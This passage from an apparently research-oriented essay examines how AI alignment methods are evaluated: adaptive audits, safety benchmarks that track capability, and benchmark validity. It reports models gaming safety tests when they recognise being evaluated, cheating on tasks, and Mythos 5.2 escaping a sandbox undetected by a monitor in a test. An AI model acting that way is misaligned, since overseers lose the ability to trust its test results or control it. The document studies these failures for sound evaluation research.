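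The opponent can also be a training process. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags an answer as deceptive, training favours any deception that the monitor misses, much as an attack favours any image that the classifier misreads. A monitor that catches all of a model's deceptive answers before this training may miss many afterwards. Collecting more answers from before the training can't reveal that weakness. Researchers would have to train a model against the monitor and then measure its honesty by another method.

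The Petri audits in the August AAR study were only partly adaptive, because the auditor was told which failure to look for but not how the method worked. In a fully adaptive audit, the auditor would also get the method's description and training data, and be told to look for cases they don't cover. For the deception method, those cases might be long conversations and practical tasks.

Someone other than the developer should run such a test. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence easily assume that it works, especially once the standard attacks fail. The 2020 re-evaluation supports using outside testers, since outsiders broke defences that, in most cases, the developers had already tried to break themselves. However, those outsiders also specialised in attacking defences, so we can't tell whether they succeeded because of their independence or their expertise.

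AI agents could reduce the work needed for independent testing. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of real published defences, while a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Models have improved greatly since then, so current agents would probably do better. Even so, an agent's failure to break a method is weak evidence that the method is robust unless the same agent can break methods with known weaknesses. Researchers can check this by including a few such methods in the test.

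### Failures without an opponent

Robustness to an unlimited adversary may be the wrong standard for ordinary failures such as sycophancy, because most people who get flattery from a chatbot are not searching for the wording that produces it. Suppose a method reduces sycophantic answers from 40% of ordinary conversations to 10%. A determined tester could probably still find a prompt that produces flattery every time, and a worst-case score would then not reflect the large benefit to users.

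Security researchers accept part of this objection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises testers to match the test to the defence's purpose, and does not count an attack outside the stated limits as a refutation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies an attacker for security reasons to give at least one realistic example. For sycophancy, a realistic opponent might be a user who repeats a false claim for ten turns rather than a program that tries a million prompts.

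Worst-case protection also has drawbacks. Defended classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary images, and some of the AARs' jailbreak fixes made models refuse harmless requests. Developers may reasonably accept them to stop an attacker, but not to prevent a failure that nobody is trying to cause.

An average over ordinary conversations can miss rare failures that matter. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search might find it. For sycophancy, the average is probably the right main score, with a deliberate search reserved for cases where agreement could do serious harm, such as when a user plans to stop taking essential medicine.

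## What safety benchmarks measure

Testing a method on new data, on new models and against adaptive attacks shows whether a gain persists, but not which property improved. If a truthfulness benchmark mostly measures general knowledge, any method that makes models more knowledgeable will raise their scores on it and on every similar benchmark, even if it doesn't make them more honest.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

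Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. The title is their word for presenting improvements in ability as progress in safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale.
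2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This sum is a model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if the order is reversed.

The capability score of a model is

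w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's distance from the average on one benchmark, in standard deviations, and each w is that benchmark's weight. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the weak teacher in the April weak-to-strong study, has a capability score of −7.56, and Llama 3 70B has 4.58. This one number accounts for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

On all the safety benchmarks below, a higher score means a safer model:

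| Benchmark | Intended property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Not seeking power in text adventures | −46.1% |
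| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, the American college-entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. By that standard, TruthfulQA is close to being another capability test. So is MT-Bench, which guided the search that produced DiscoPOP. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly follow capability.

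A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which half it belongs to. Two tests of image classifiers are both presented as measures of adversarial robustness. On ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of difficult photographs, scores correlated 97.9% with ordinary accuracy. Under an attack that searches for a change to each image that will make the classifier fail, the correlation was −41.8%.

The formula for a score can also mix ability with the intended property. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration is the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence p and is right a share a of the time, it is

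(p − a)² + a(1 − a)

If a model claims confidence p and is right a fraction a of the time, its expected Brier score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a), where lower is better. The first term measures miscalibration, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that claims 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. An overconfident model that claims 99% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.098, which is much better. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they measured only miscalibration.

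A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, as they acknowledge, since random scores would not correlate with capability either. Moderate correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 40%, their threshold for "low", is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70%. The correlations above 75% are much safer to interpret.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and new training methods could change the results. For example, if developers trained their most capable models hardest against sycophancy, the negative correlation for sycophancy could disappear. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the correlations as training changes. The underlying idea is that a score should agree with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other properties (discriminant validity).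 *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both criteria to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

Correlations between models do not directly show why a method raised one model's score. The August study of AARs compared each target model before and after training. Greater ability is unlikely to explain the higher scores there, because instruction-following got worse in all ten failures. Strongly negative correlations may matter more for such studies, because where weaker models look safer, a method can raise the score by damaging the model. For example, a model that lost all its knowledge of biology would do very well on WMDP. The August study's capability checks guard against this, but only for drops of more than about 11 points.

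### How benchmark designers justify their tests

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how designers support the claim that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each selected paper.

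| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The designers define the property they want to measure | 78.2% |
| They give evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| They compare the benchmark with others for similar properties | 35.2% |
| They compare it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| They use statistical tests or estimate uncertainty | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

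Even where designers gave a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks for this problem and give "harmlessness" as an example. One team may count a refusal to explain how locks work as harmless, while another may count it as a failure to help. A method could then raise one harmlessness score and lower the other, even though neither benchmark contains an error.

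Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

- Define the property precisely.
- Measure that property and nothing else.
- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- State the limits of any reused data.
- Check whether models have already seen the items.
- Report uncertainty.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the link between the benchmark and the property.

The advice on choosing items matters because at least 27% of the benchmarks used whatever data was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

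Error analysis would be especially useful for alignment methods. If a sycophancy fix works by making the model contradict every user, the model's score on false claims will rise, but anyone who reads a few dozen of its replies to true claims will see that it contradicts those too.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which probably include many safety tests.

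### Recognising the test

A model may also score well because it recognises that it is in a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) draws a parallel with psychology experiments, in which people behave differently when they know the test conditions. Let r be the share of test conversations that a model recognises as tests, p its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises one, and q its rate when it does not:

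measured misbehaviour = r × p + (1 − r) × q

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and it never mistakes a real conversation for a test. A training method that raises the share of tests the model recognises from 30% to 80%, and changes nothing else, will cut measured misbehaviour from 14.6% to 5.6%. In real use, the model will still misbehave 20% of the time.

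In a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, a training method reduced deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the researchers also showed that recognising a test causes models to deceive less, so part of the improvement may exist only in tests. Apollo Research describes cases in which o3 answered honestly only because it had correctly inferred that it was in an alignment test.

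Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. A model can consider this without concluding that it is being evaluated or acting on that conclusion, so 96% is not an estimate of how many results are misleading.

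The small open models in the AAR studies may recognise tests less often, but this could change quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use at OpenAI. In both settings, an agent had to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct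 objective shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted them substantially in the other.

A small experiment with Claude models seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which the models often cheated and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

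### What a check for recognition can rule out

In the August study's runs on larger models, the researchers rejected methods that made a model show more signs of knowing it was in a test. This check guards against a visible rise in the formula's r, but not against a method that lowers only p. Suppose a model recognises half of all tests and misbehaves 20% of the time everywhere. If training cuts the rate to 2% only in the tests the model recognises, measured misbehaviour falls to 11% while r stays at 50%. The method would pass the check, but the model would behave no better in real use.

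A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Noticing that a scenario looks artificial probably takes much less thought. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though AISI has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the weakening in monitorability happened faster than they had expected.

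Other checks look beyond the written reasoning:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often the model mentions a test | A rise in stated recognition | Recognition that the model does not write down |
| Tell some copies of the model that it is a test, and what the test measures | Behaviour that depends on this information | An effect of recognition in models that had already guessed |
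| Suppress the internal signal for recognition | Misbehaviour that the signal was holding back | Recognition through other internal signals |
| Replay real conversations with the new model | Problems that artificial scenarios miss | Rare failures, or failures in situations that have not yet occurred |

When Anthropic suppressed one direction in a Claude model's activations linked to recognising tests, misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Ivanov quotes this result in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* from a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Suppressing random directions had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The technique requires access to a model's internals, which Apollo Research (2026) argues outside evaluators now need.

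Replaying real conversations gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes using such conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate how a new model would behave after release. However, a replay can cover only the kinds of situation that users have already created.

Since no check fully rules out that a model recognized the test, a good result supports only a limited conclusion. AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research on their own initiative. Neither did, but AISI noted that knowing about the evaluation might have changed their behavior.

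### Five passed tests with one flaw

A model that recognises tests could pass a benchmark, a held-out benchmark and an audit for the same wrong reason. Shared errors of this kind are central to Bowkis and colleagues' argument. Because people have only proxies, they must judge what each result implies and then combine many results into an overall estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues argue that both steps can go badly wrong even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage the research.

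Optimisation concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose a set of papers contains ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch nine of the obvious errors but only one of the subtle ones. After corrections, nine of the ten remaining errors are subtle. Training agents to win reviewers' approval has a similar effect, because it discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

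Results are difficult to combine because their errors may be related. In one example, ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong. Agents can make the same errors because they share weights and training data, and reviewers can do so because they share biases.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all candidate methods work and pass every test, while the other half are useless but have a 10% chance of passing each test. One method has passed five tests.

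| How the tests' errors are related | Chance that a useless method passes all five | Chance that a method that passed all five is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1⁵ = 0.001% | 0.001% |
| A shared flaw causes a fifth of each test's errors | About 2% | About 2% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 9% |

With fully shared errors, the last four tests add no information. Even a small shared flaw greatly raises the chance that a useless method passes all five tests. In the middle row, the flaw lets such a method through 2% of the time, which makes its chance of passing all five about 2,000 times as high as with independent errors. Adding five more tests would barely reduce that chance, because they would have the same flaw.

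The August study's tests lie between the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and graded the Petri audits, so a blind spot in that model could have affected every audit score. The public benchmarks did not all depend on Sonnet's judgement, so an error shared by all the tests is unlikely. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. The mixture helps most if the methods fail for different reasons. A model's ability to recognise tests could affect both the fixed tests and the audits, but should matter less when researchers monitor real use.

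Monitors can also fail to detect some actions. In a simulated test with weak defences, AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards.

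Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how large shared errors are in practice, and they concede that many of today's mistakes are fairly easy to catch. They mainly warn about later stages, when agents design their own metrics and a flaw in one metric could spread to all the research that relies on it.

### When a benchmark decides

Defenders of automated research can reply that, when a failure is well characterised, testing on an objective benchmark settles whether a method works. If the scoring rule is fixed, a persuasive paper by an agent cannot change the method's score. The InnovationEval results support this reply, since measurements revealed weaknesses that the agents had left out of their write-ups.

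The reply is weaker than it looks, because people still have to choose the benchmark, which is a fuzzy task. The August study's jailbreak teams had clear scores, yet almost none of their gains carried over to other refusal benchmarks. Optimisation also selects for methods whose faults the benchmark does not measure, much as it selects for errors that reviewers miss. Benchmark scoring may also depend on fallible judgement. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of benchmarks used a language model as a judge for at least part of the score.

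How widely the reply applies depends on whether researchers can compare the benchmark with the failure itself. For prompt injection, they can often check whether an attack succeeded, for example by seeing whether the model revealed a password. For sycophancy, they can sample real conversations and check whether the model agrees with false claims less often. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison shows that such checks can uncover a gap between tests and real use. If the benchmark is misleading, developers can usually correct it before the failure does great harm.

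Researchers can score a method objectively on model organisms with planted goals, but they cannot safely check those scores against the real failure, in which a model acts on a hidden goal only when it could do serious damage.
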